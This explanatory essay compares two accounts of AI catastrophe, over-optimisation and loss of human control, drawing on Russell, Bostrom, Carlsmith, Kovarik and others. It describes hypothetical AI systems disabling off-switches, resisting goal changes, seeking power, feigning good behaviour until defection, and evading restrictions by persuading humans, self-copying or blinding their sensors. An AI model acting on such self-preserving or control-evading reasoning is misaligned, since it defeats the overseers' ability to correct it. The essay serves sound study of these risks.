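# AI catastrophe as loss of human control and as over-optimisation: the arguments on each side

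## The two accounts and how to tell them apart

A catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) means harm on the scale of human extinction, or of people permanently losing their say over the future. Researchers disagree about how likely it is. Those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, are among the most pessimistic. In *The Problem* (2024), they expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. But people who share that expectation still disagree about what would cause the catastrophe.

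On the over-optimisation account, a powerful system pursues a narrow objective so intensely that it destroys whatever the objective omits. This can happen without malfunction or malice, because the system is doing what its objective rewards, and the damage grows with the system's capability.

On the loss-of-control account, the danger is that people become unable to notice and correct what is going wrong. Any mistake can then become permanent, whether a single ruthless system caused the loss of control or a long series of small conveniences did.

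The two accounts also call for different remedies. If over-optimisation causes the catastrophe, developers need to give systems better objectives or build systems that pursue their objectives less aggressively. If loss of control causes it, even well-behaved systems become dangerous once people have handed too much over to them, so people need to keep the ability to step in.

### King Midas and the gorillas

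In his slides, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, illustrates loss of control with the question of whether gorillas are glad they created humans, and over-optimisation with the story of King Midas.

Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. Russell traces the same mistake to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that catastrophe then requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. He gives an example in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. Someone tells a machine to return carbon dioxide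 to its pre-industrial level. The machine finds that human economic activity produces the gas, and gets rid of the humans. Adding a rule blocks one route to that result but leaves others open. If the machine is forbidden to kill, it spends decades persuading people that having children is immoral, which gets the same result more slowly.

Russell still makes this argument. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell responded that machine goals cannot perfectly match human ones, in remarks relayed in Ukrainian by InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He said fixed objectives worked well enough in laboratories, where a robot could do little more than drive to the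 lift or greet a visitor. An incomplete objective does harm when the machine has many more ways to act.

The gorilla problem comes from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that Scott Emmons quotes at length. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. Russell asks whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Human objectives play no part in this description. Gorillas would be just as dependent on humans if a generation of humans were kind and attentive to them. Russell told Carroll that once a species has ceded control to another that does not care about it, the details of how it ends do not matter.

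Russell treats the two images as compatible. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, which sounds like the gorilla problem, and Russell reads this as a prediction about machines with fixed objectives. The link is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a capable machine with a fixed objective would gather resources and defend itself against interference. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

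Russell's proposed cure also connects the two problems. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) describes work in which Russell and colleagues asked when a robot would leave its off-switch alone. To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Switching itself off yields 0. If it announces the plan and waits, the owner, who knows what she wants, allows a good plan and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working. A robot that is certain of its objective expects to gain nothing by waiting, and to lose value if the owner might press the switch, so it disables the switch.

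Making a robot uncertain about its objective, which is a repair for the Midas problem, thus also preserves people's ability to intervene. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, described the ability to switch a machine off as the core of the control problem. But this safeguard depends on an owner who is paying attention, knows what she wants and could manage without the robot if she switched it off. People who have come to rely on the robot for everything may meet none of these conditions, and the robot's design does not help them do so.

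### What over-optimisation involves

A proxy objective is a measurable target that a system is given or learns, and that stands in for what people want. Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for outcomes that score highly on its objective. A process that picks the best of ten million plans applies far more pressure than one that picks the best of ten. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks what we want stops tracking it under strong optimisation pressure.

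In a hypothetical school that uses exam scores as a proxy for learning, drilling pupils for x hours a week raises scores by 10x points. Drilling also crowds out other lessons, so actual learning changes by 10x − x². At two hours, the score is up 20 and learning is up 16, so the proxy seems to work well. Learning peaks at five hours, with a gain of 25. At ten hours, the score is up 100 but learning is back where it began, and any more drilling leaves pupils worse off than none. Over-optimisation means pursuing an objective so hard that the result gets worse by the standard the objective was meant to serve. In this school it starts after the fifth hour, although the proxy has the same flaw at every level of drilling.

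Over-optimisation differs from plain error in that the harm depends on how hard the objective is pursued. A bad objective does little damage when pursued weakly, and may even do good when pursued moderately. Reward hacking is a narrower term for getting a high score from a training or test signal without doing the intended task, as a pupil would by stealing the answers.

For over-optimisation to threaten everyone, a system has to keep pushing in the same direction for a long time and across many actions. That requires coherence, the degree to which a system's actions, including its mistakes, serve one consistent goal. An incoherent system may still do a lot of harm, but its actions partly cancel each other out.

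Current systems fit this description less clearly than the Midas story suggests. Russell conceded in 2024 that large language models do not optimise a fixed objective. Their developers train them to imitate people, who have goals, so the models are likely to absorb human goals and pursue them as their own. He thought this made matters worse, but it weakens the comparison with Midas because nobody specified those goals. Reinforcement learning fits the comparison somewhat better, because developers reward a model for raising a score.

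### What people lose when they lose control

Human agency is people's ability, alone or together, to form their own aims and change what happens according to those aims. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the actions of AI systems, or of a society run through them.

Many writers use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean an AI system escaping its constraints. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature seldom explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer has mastered his fields but goes hungry because he cannot cook, which shows that controlling a thing does not guarantee getting what one wanted from it. They argue that people can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough.

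This definition extends the loss-of-control account beyond the gorilla analogy, which still requires a more capable species. But it is broad. Chin and colleagues accept that loss-of-control scenarios in their sense have existed for a long time, so meeting the definition cannot by itself make a scenario catastrophic. They also treat control as a matter of degree, held by particular people at particular levels, so a town may lose its say over its water supply while the country keeps control of its laws. Loss of control becomes catastrophic when it reaches the highest level, where people would otherwise repair failures at lower levels.

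Loss of control can be abrupt or gradual. In the abrupt case, AI systems act against or around human direction over a short period. Gradual loss happens as decisions pass to AI step by step, which can occur without any system acting against human direction. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that control could be lost gradually, leaving people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. Accumulative risk combines gradual and abrupt change. Small disruptions weaken society's resilience over the years, and then a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

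### Recoverable states

The loss-of-control account needs a way to say when control can no longer be recovered, and control theory has one. The recoverable states are those from which some available course of action keeps human agency intact for good. Control theorists call this kind of set the viability kernel. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) illustrates it with a hovering spaceship that has two levels of thrust and is pulled harder by gravity near the ground. The ship has five states, and the fifth is a crash. From states 1, 2 and 3 it can stay up forever, though in state 3 only one action allows this. In state 4 it has not yet crashed, but no action can prevent a crash.

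In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) call states of this kind unviable, meaning that they lead to failure in finite time whatever anyone does.

The following illustration is invented, and its numbers measure nothing real. Let h, between 0 and 1, stand for people's ability to correct their institutions. It erodes by 0.05 a year. Effort restores at most 0.1h a year, because people repair institutions by means of institutions, and weak ones make weak tools. Below 0.2, agency is gone. With full effort, h therefore changes each year by

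0.1h − 0.05 = 0.1 × (h − 0.5).

When h is above 0.5, this is positive and h can rise. At exactly 0.5, full effort only holds h steady. Below 0.5, h falls however hard people try, and it falls faster the lower it gets.

| Starting h | With full effort from the first day | With no effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | rises to 1 in about 16 years | falls to 0.2 in 8 years |
| 0.5 | stays at 0.5 | falls to 0.2 in 6 years |
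| 0.49 | falls to 0.2 in about 34 years | falls to 0.2 in just under 6 years |
| 0.4 | falls to 0.2 in about 11 years | falls to 0.2 in 4 years |
| 0.3 | falls to 0.2 in about 4 years | falls to 0.2 in 2 years |

A society at 0.4 has not failed, and its people still correct a good deal. But its gap below 0.5 grows in proportion to e^(0.1t), where t is the time in years, so the gap triples from 0.1 to 0.3, bringing h down to 0.2, in 10 × ln 3, or about 11 years. The society at 0.49 is in some ways more alarming, because its institutions will appear to work for a full generation before it reaches the same end.

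The model has no optimiser. A society can drift out of the recoverable states without any human or machine aiming for that. A sudden shock can also push it out, and, as in the accumulative account, the effect depends on where the society starts. A loss of 0.15 takes one society from 0.9 to 0.75, where it can recover, and another from 0.6 to 0.45, where it cannot. The edge of the recoverable states can move too, because it equals the erosion rate divided by the repair rate. Either a ruthless AI system or pleasant software that everyone likes might raise erosion from 0.05 to 0.07 a year. The edge would then move from 0.5 to 0.7, and a society at 0.6 would become unrecoverable even though h had not changed.

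The result depends mostly on the assumption that the power to repair h shrinks as h falls. If effort could restore 0.1 a year at any level of h, it would always outpace erosion and there would be no point of no return. Someone who thinks that societies rally when things get bad enough should reject the model because of this assumption.

Even in engineering, the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states is hard to find. The method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) starts from an incomplete list of the states from which safety is already lost, so a step that looks safe by that list may still lead to a violation later. Nobody has even an incomplete list of such states for a society. A recoverable state also need not be a good one. Heim and colleagues point out that a walking robot can be able to stay upright while obstacles keep it from ever reaching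 its destination. People might likewise keep their agency permanently but use it badly.

### A cause and a condition

Over-optimisation is a cause, something a process does, while loss of control is a condition people are in. Like a fire and a locked exit, the two can occur together or separately.

Conn imagines a household robot that is told to cook a tasty, high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and cooks the cat. This is over-optimisation without loss of control, because the owner can still switch the robot off.

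Russell's example of loss of control without over-optimisation is E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people grow feeble as machines take over the running of civilisation. In Russell's version, the machines might even prefer not to take over, but people find exertion tiring and build them a little too helpful.

The climate machine that removes humanity to clean the air involves both over-optimisation and loss of control, because it pushes one target to the limit and leaves nobody to correct it. A robot vacuum cleaner that smears a kitten's mess across the carpet involves neither. On Conn's description, it has no goal to over-pursue and is running a fixed procedure in a situation its designers did not foresee. Its owner can still pick it up and clean the floor.

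### Two questions to ask of a case

When a catastrophe involves both over-optimisation and loss of human control, one has to ask what would have happened without each to tell which mattered. The intensity question is whether pursuing the objective less intensely would have prevented the harm, and the correction question is whether humans could have prevented it if they had kept the ability to correct the system.

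Both questions need limits, or the answer is always yes. A system that pursues nothing cannot cause harm through what it pursues, and people who could correct a system perfectly would prevent any harm. So the intensity question has to be about a system that still does a useful version of its job, and the correction question has to be about an ability to correct the system that people had before or could realistically have kept.

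With those limits, the answer for the cat's death is yes to the intensity question and no to the correction question. A robot that gave up when it found the fridge empty would have spared the cat, whereas the owner could switch the robot off at any time and this did not help. The answers for Forster's world are the reverse. Nothing there pursues a goal so intensely that it needs moderating, but people who had kept the skill and habit of running things could have changed course. For the vacuum cleaner, both answers are no, and the case has no bearing on the dispute.

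For the climate machine, the answer to both questions is yes. A milder version would have planted some trees, and a working off-switch would have stopped the extreme one. Defenders of either account can claim the case equally well, so it doesn't help decide between them. Evidence favors one explanation over another only when it is more likely under the first than under the second. Deaths in a fire behind a locked exit, for example, don't help establish whether fires or locked exits are the main danger, because we would expect such deaths either way.

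Much of the best-known material combines the two accounts. In a single sentence from 1960, which Russell quotes in his slides, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" and whose purpose may not be the one we really desire. Russell's comparison with the fossil fuel industry also combines them. He described the industry to Carroll as an algorithm that maximises profit and is destroying the world while "we are unable to stop it". Some listeners will take this to be about the pursuit of profit, and others will take it to be about governments' inability to stop the industry.

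The cases that matter most are those where the answer to only one of the two questions is yes, because they show that one remedy would have been enough and the other would have failed. If a harm happened while people kept every power to correct it, that is evidence that protecting those powers is not enough. There is similar reason to doubt that restraining optimisers is enough if a harm built up without anything pursuing a goal intensely.

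Real events are usually harder to sort. In the stock market "flash crash" that Russell recounted to Carroll, trading algorithms interacted in a way that experts still do not fully understand and wiped a trillion dollars off share values in about 20 minutes. Circuit breakers built into the market let people halt trading and undo the trades, and this ability to correct clearly limited the damage. Without knowing the mechanism, it is hard to say whether gentler algorithms would have avoided the crash. Such an event can still be better evidence than an invented story, because whoever invents a story also chooses its answers. Even when a thought experiment establishes that a route to catastrophe makes sense, it takes observation to show that real events follow it.

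## The paperclip maximiser

The best-known story about over-optimisation concerns a machine that makes paperclips. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's short paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom first mentions paperclips to show that a machine's motives need not resemble ours. A superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". He later writes that such a machine might come about if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would then turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

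Despite this risk, Bostrom advised building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He expected it to arrive sooner or later, and thought it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons built with nanotechnology.

### What the story assumes

The story is only a few sentences long. Most of the argument behind it comes from a later paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The argument depends on four premises.

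Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that levels of intelligence and final goals can occur in almost any combination, at least in principle. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a machine could be superb at finding ways to make paperclips without ever concluding that it should pursue something else. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible and does not imply that paperclip goals are likely. Bostrom separately claims that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would probably be easier to build into a machine than human values.

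The story also needs a goal with no natural stopping point. "As many as possible" has none, but Bostrom argues that a modest goal may not have one either. Suppose a machine has to make exactly 32 paperclips and chooses whatever gives the highest expected score. Once it has made them, it can still raise its expected score by checking that it counted correctly, then checking again.

In an invented example, a machine scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and after making the paperclips it is 99% sure it has succeeded. Each round of checking and repair removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, so the first round adds 0.009 to the expected score, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. These gains shrink but never reach zero, so a machine with no better way to raise its score keeps checking, and keeps gathering resources to check with. If each round also lowered its score by 0.0005, it would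 stop after two. Bostrom therefore limits his claim to cases where continuing has no relevant downside for the agent. Harm to people lowers this machine's score only if its objective includes that harm.

Instrumental convergence, which also links Russell's two images, explains why a paperclip machine would seek anything other than wire. Bostrom lists five things that would help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. This would put people at risk, because they are made of matter the machine could use and they might interfere with it.

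Finally, the machine must be able to overpower anyone who tries to correct it. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom thinks it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. The 2012 paper is more cautious and allows that an agent may not benefit from expanding if it faces others of similar power or lacks efficient ways to turn raw matter into something useful.

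| Premise | What it explains in the story | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | The machine becomes brilliant and still wants only paperclips | It outgrows the goal |
| No stopping point | It carries on after filling every order | It finishes and stops |
| Instrumental convergence | It seizes resources and treats people as obstacles | It makes paperclips by ordinary means |
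| Power to defeat correction | People try to stop it and fail | They switch it off and lose a factory |

The premises also imply that good behaviour is weak evidence that a machine is safe. A machine may cooperate for years because cooperation produces the most paperclips. Bostrom writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to get more paperclips by destroying humanity.

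### The argument without the paperclips

Many people reject the story because nobody would give a powerful machine such a silly goal. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a version that does not depend on one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also avoids the assumption that an AI system maximises a single score. His argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it, and all of them concern the period up to 2070:

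1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
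4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six hold at about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

Training can give a system a goal that nobody intended. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead. This can happen even though the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted, and they would notice it only in a maze where the arrow is somewhere other than the exit.

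Carlsmith separates harmful goals from dangerous ones. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. This could hurt many people, but it does not threaten the whole future. The system would become far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted engineers' attempts to remove it. He treats the step from flawed goals to power-seeking as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce systems that never consider plans that involve seeking power, even where such plans would work, though he suspects that this would be "a delicate dance".

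The best-known current defenders of the pessimistic conclusion are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument also doesn't depend on a careless programmer. They argue that because developers train modern AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, the systems end up with preferences that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence would pursue those preferences at humanity's expense. They are much more certain than Carlsmith. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that, under anything like current conditions, the most likely result of building superhuman AI is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes this line in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) and points out that Bostrom hedged most of his claims.

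### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) generalise the paperclip example into the hypothesis that humanity would die out if a system pursued almost any specified goal to the extreme. They call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It is weak because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. It leaves open how much optimisation would be fatal and whether anyone could build a system capable of that much, so someone who thinks AI is safe in practice can accept it. Kovarik and his co-authors take no position on whether it is true.

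Kovarik and colleagues examine an argument that resembles Bostrom's. It holds that people cannot specify their values perfectly, that a flawed goal gives an agent reason to take the world apart for resources when people need it intact, and that restrictions on the agent will fail if it is powerful enough. To illustrate the last step, they imagine a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot might talk a human into acting for it, build a second robot that nobody told to stay inside, damage its own cameras so that it cannot see the chalk, or do something its owners never thought of.

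One might hope to settle the matter with a mathematical model. Kovarik and colleagues doubt this, and explain why with a rocket. Someone argues that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test that argument, however exact its other details are. In the same way, a model that could test the extinction argument needs at least these features:

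- Ideas such as "human" and "harm" must not be basic ingredients of the model. If the agent simply has two buttons, "help" and "harm", the difficulty of specifying values has vanished.
- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle nearly everything.
- Some outcomes must stand for human extinction.
- There must be some way round restrictions, such as other agents to influence, the ability to copy itself, or restrictions that are physical objects it can break.

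Each feature makes the model harder to solve, and a model with all of them may be too complex for even an outstanding team of experts to find the best strategy and prove it is best. The obvious alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which creates that very danger. Extinction by AI might therefore be, in their phrase, "invisible to existing scientific methods".

Because of this difficulty, a toy model is weak evidence about the hypothesis, whether its agent destroys everything or behaves well. Kovarik and colleagues still think researchers might learn something by splitting the question into parts and testing them separately. The laboratory work on flawed measures covers one such part.

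### Optimisation without an agent

Some versions of the argument don't assume a machine that wants anything. Imagine a program that searches through billions of plans for making paperclips, prints the one with the highest predicted output, and stops. It has no desire to survive or to have its plan used. But plans that secure more resources and deal with opposition in advance will tend to produce more paperclips, so the search favours them, and the danger comes from the plan itself. Bostrom allowed for this when he wrote that the orthogonality thesis could hold for an "optimization process" that has nothing resembling beliefs or desires.

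Carlsmith describes a more realistic case in which a company automates the strategic work of its chief executive. One system predicts long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first will rate highly. A third predicts whether human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. Together the systems plan as if they were trying to maximise earnings within the law, although none of them individually is trying to do so.

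However, somebody has to carry out a printed plan, and the plan cannot stop people from reading it and refusing. For the search program to cause a catastrophe, people must either fail to understand the plan or have set up other machines to execute such plans unread. Carlsmith expects some pressure towards unread execution, because human checks delay the systems around them more as those systems get faster. Without an agent, the story therefore depends more on people giving up their ability to intervene.

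### Could so clever a machine keep so stupid a goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard case is invalid because its premises use the word "intelligence" in two senses. When Bostrom and others say that superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

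Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program called AlphaGo+++. It is supposed to work out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it is not supposed to work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary, because a system that can think about things outside the game, such as banks, should also be able to think about its goal. Humans do this, and sometimes change their goals as a result.

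Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go machine can consider the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility". But if utility means games won, killing everyone without changing the number of wins has a utility of exactly zero. The sentence is then false, and more intelligence makes the machine less likely to believe it.

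The machine can also reflect on its goal, but it can only judge the alternatives by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser changes its goal, and offer 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

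Häggström concedes that the machine might abandon its goal if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. He also admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes from the start that an agent can have a stable final goal.

Häggström is right on the narrow point that a machine able to plan a bank robbery in order to win at Go is already dangerous, and that being good at robbery does not force it to reconsider the goal of winning at Go. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage. But the circularity matters, because real systems get their goals from training, and whether those goals are stable depends on the systems, not on how intelligence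 is defined.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) also challenges the stability of goals, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve them. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. A commenter in a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper accepts that an agent could work this way, but expects developers to build agents that judge the whole future by the values they hold now. Such an agent has a reason to protect its values, whether or not rationality requires it.

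### Does instrumental convergence follow?

Gallow uses decision theory to test instrumental convergence. He first distinguishes the claim that having resources would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue them, which people often confuse. Being a billionaire would help most of us achieve our aims, yet few of us try to become one, because trying would take a great deal of effort and sacrifice and would probably fail. Only the second claim is about how a superintelligence is likely to behave.

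He then supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices become more likely than chance. He finds that the agent tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to keep more choices open for later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

A simple case shows why an agent might prefer to keep its options open. The agent faces four possible outcomes and knows only that its ranking of them is random. One door leads to a single outcome, and a second leads to a room where it can choose among the other three. Its favourite is behind the second door with probability 3/4. Gallow warns that keeping options open coincides with gaining resources, and so with seeking power, only in some decisions. Acquiring an empire would only delay an agent whose one aim is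 to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. He concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, but suspects that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. Developers do not choose goals at random, and their choices could make the danger greater or smaller. Carlsmith expects demand for systems that run factories and companies and pursue political aims over long periods. Money, computers and influence help with nearly all such work, so instrumental convergence could hold for the goals people will pay for even if it fails for most possible goals. But developers also train against visible power-seeking, and assuming random desires leaves that out too.

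In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin challenges a smaller step in the argument. Nearly all philosophers accept that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. Bostrom's argument therefore requires that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Whether it does depends on what "promoting" a goal means. Sharadin considers the two main kinds of account, one based on probability and the other on how well an act fits the goal, and argues that neither supports the claim Bostrom needs.

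This may undermine the claim about almost all goals, but it gives less reason to think people are safe, because Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems seek power. He also sketches a version of the argument that does not mention reasons. If a system reliably produces a certain kind of result across many complicated situations, one might expect it to seek power in a new situation where power would help produce that result. This prediction concerns how trained behaviour generalises, and a theory of promotion neither supports nor refutes it. Carlsmith notes that the prediction is weaker if training also selected against power-seeking.

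### Corporations and language models

In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts objects that the argument also applies to corporations. A large corporation pursues goals, can do far more than any individual, and aims at something other than human welfare. If those traits were enough to cause catastrophe, corporations should already have destroyed us. They do harm, but few people think that creating one endangers humanity.

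The usual reply is that corporations are made of people. Bostrom had already denied that they count as superintelligences, because they are too loosely integrated and do many things worse than a single human. Carlsmith adds that human abilities limit them and human values guide them, neither of which would be true of a company staffed entirely by machines. This reply is good, but it makes our safety depend on people inside and outside corporations being able to refuse, resign, regulate and sue. Corporations may pursue profit very hard and still remain open to correction, though Russell's comparison with the fossil fuel industry is a reminder that correction can fail.

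A different objection is that language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, do not behave like maximisers in ordinary use. If someone asks for a recipe, they give one and stop. Bostrom thought a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. A language model is not such a copy, but it learns a good deal about what people want.

One reply, from Carlsmith, suggests that training a system merely to predict text could produce internal planning that its designers neither intended nor noticed, and that rewarding systems for long tasks pushes them further towards lasting goals. This is plausible, and experiments on whether models' errors serve a consistent goal provide some evidence about it. Another reply is that a capable maximiser would behave well until it could safely stop doing so. This could be true, but if good behaviour is just as likely from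 a hidden maximiser as from a harmless system, then good behaviour is not evidence for either.

### Asking the two questions

A less intense version of the machine would have filled its orders and stopped, so the answer to the intensity question is yes. The case of the 32 paperclips shows that a smaller target might not be enough. The machine would need a rule that lets it stop when it is, say, 99% sure of the result, and the rule would have to cover its efforts to make sure.

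The catastrophe in Bostrom's story also depends on the machine being strong enough to stop its programmers from correcting it. They could change its goal before they started it, and if they had kept that ability, they would have used it as soon as the paperclips began to pile up. If the machine had the same goal but its owners had a working off switch, they would lose only a factory and its materials. If nobody could stop the machine but it halted after filling its last order, people would survive, though they would have to live alongside something they could not turn off.

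Over-optimisation explains why the machine disables the switch. Doing so leads to more paperclips, and a machine that pursued its goal less intensely would have had no reason to. Someone who favours the over-optimisation account can therefore answer that only this problem is fundamental. But whether the machine can defeat people depends on how powerful it is compared with them. Bostrom assumes that power separately, as do Kovarik and colleagues in the step where restrictions fail. Carlsmith discusses correction as a separate stage, at which people might well succeed. The story thus gives a reason to expect that intense pursuit of a goal will lead to attempts to take control, but it cannot be evidence that over-optimisation is sufficient for catastrophe.

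Carlsmith's version is closer to the loss-of-control account. His systems need not maximise anything, and there may be many of them competing with one another. He thinks short-term objectives give systems less reason to seek power, so making systems less ambitious would still help. But his argument ends with people permanently losing power, which he counts as an existential catastrophe in his sixth premise. He allows that someone who expected the systems to create a good future could think the loss much less bad. He does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over machines, and he thinks sharing power with AI might be right if people chose it deliberately and understood the choice.

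Bostrom's 2003 paper also describes a false utopia, a failure that has attracted much less attention than the paperclips. A superintelligence might create a world that looks good to us now but has permanently lost "things essential to human flourishing". It is unclear whether gentler optimisation would prevent this, because people might ask for the same world and get it more slowly. Being able to change course would more clearly help, because the people living there might then get back what they had lost.

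## Experiments that optimise a flawed measure too far

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes Russell's explanation of why a narrow objective damages what it leaves out. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of those variables. The neglected variables take up resources that the system could use for its objective.

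### When an omission becomes costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of them. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation service values the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users have limited attention, the squares of these four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

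Suppose the service starts with the values in the first row below, which are invented, and that no attribute can fall below 0.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the service had neglected revenue and engagement. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy score but eliminates the remaining diversity and well-being. The proxy measures neither, so optimising it leads to a trade the designer would never accept.

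Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could still lower it to get more of something the proxy includes, so it would not have settled. This outcome may be tolerable, as with the service in the table, which ends up only slightly worse than it began.

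Their main theorem says when the loss has no limit. It assumes that the person always wants more of every attribute, that more of each uses up more of what the world allows, and that the robot eventually pushes a fixed proxy as high as it will go. Two further conditions then matter:

- Nobody can keep the total value up by piling up one attribute without limit while another collapses.
- The missing attributes can fall far enough.

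Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value to the person below any given level. If the first condition fails, the robot can fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

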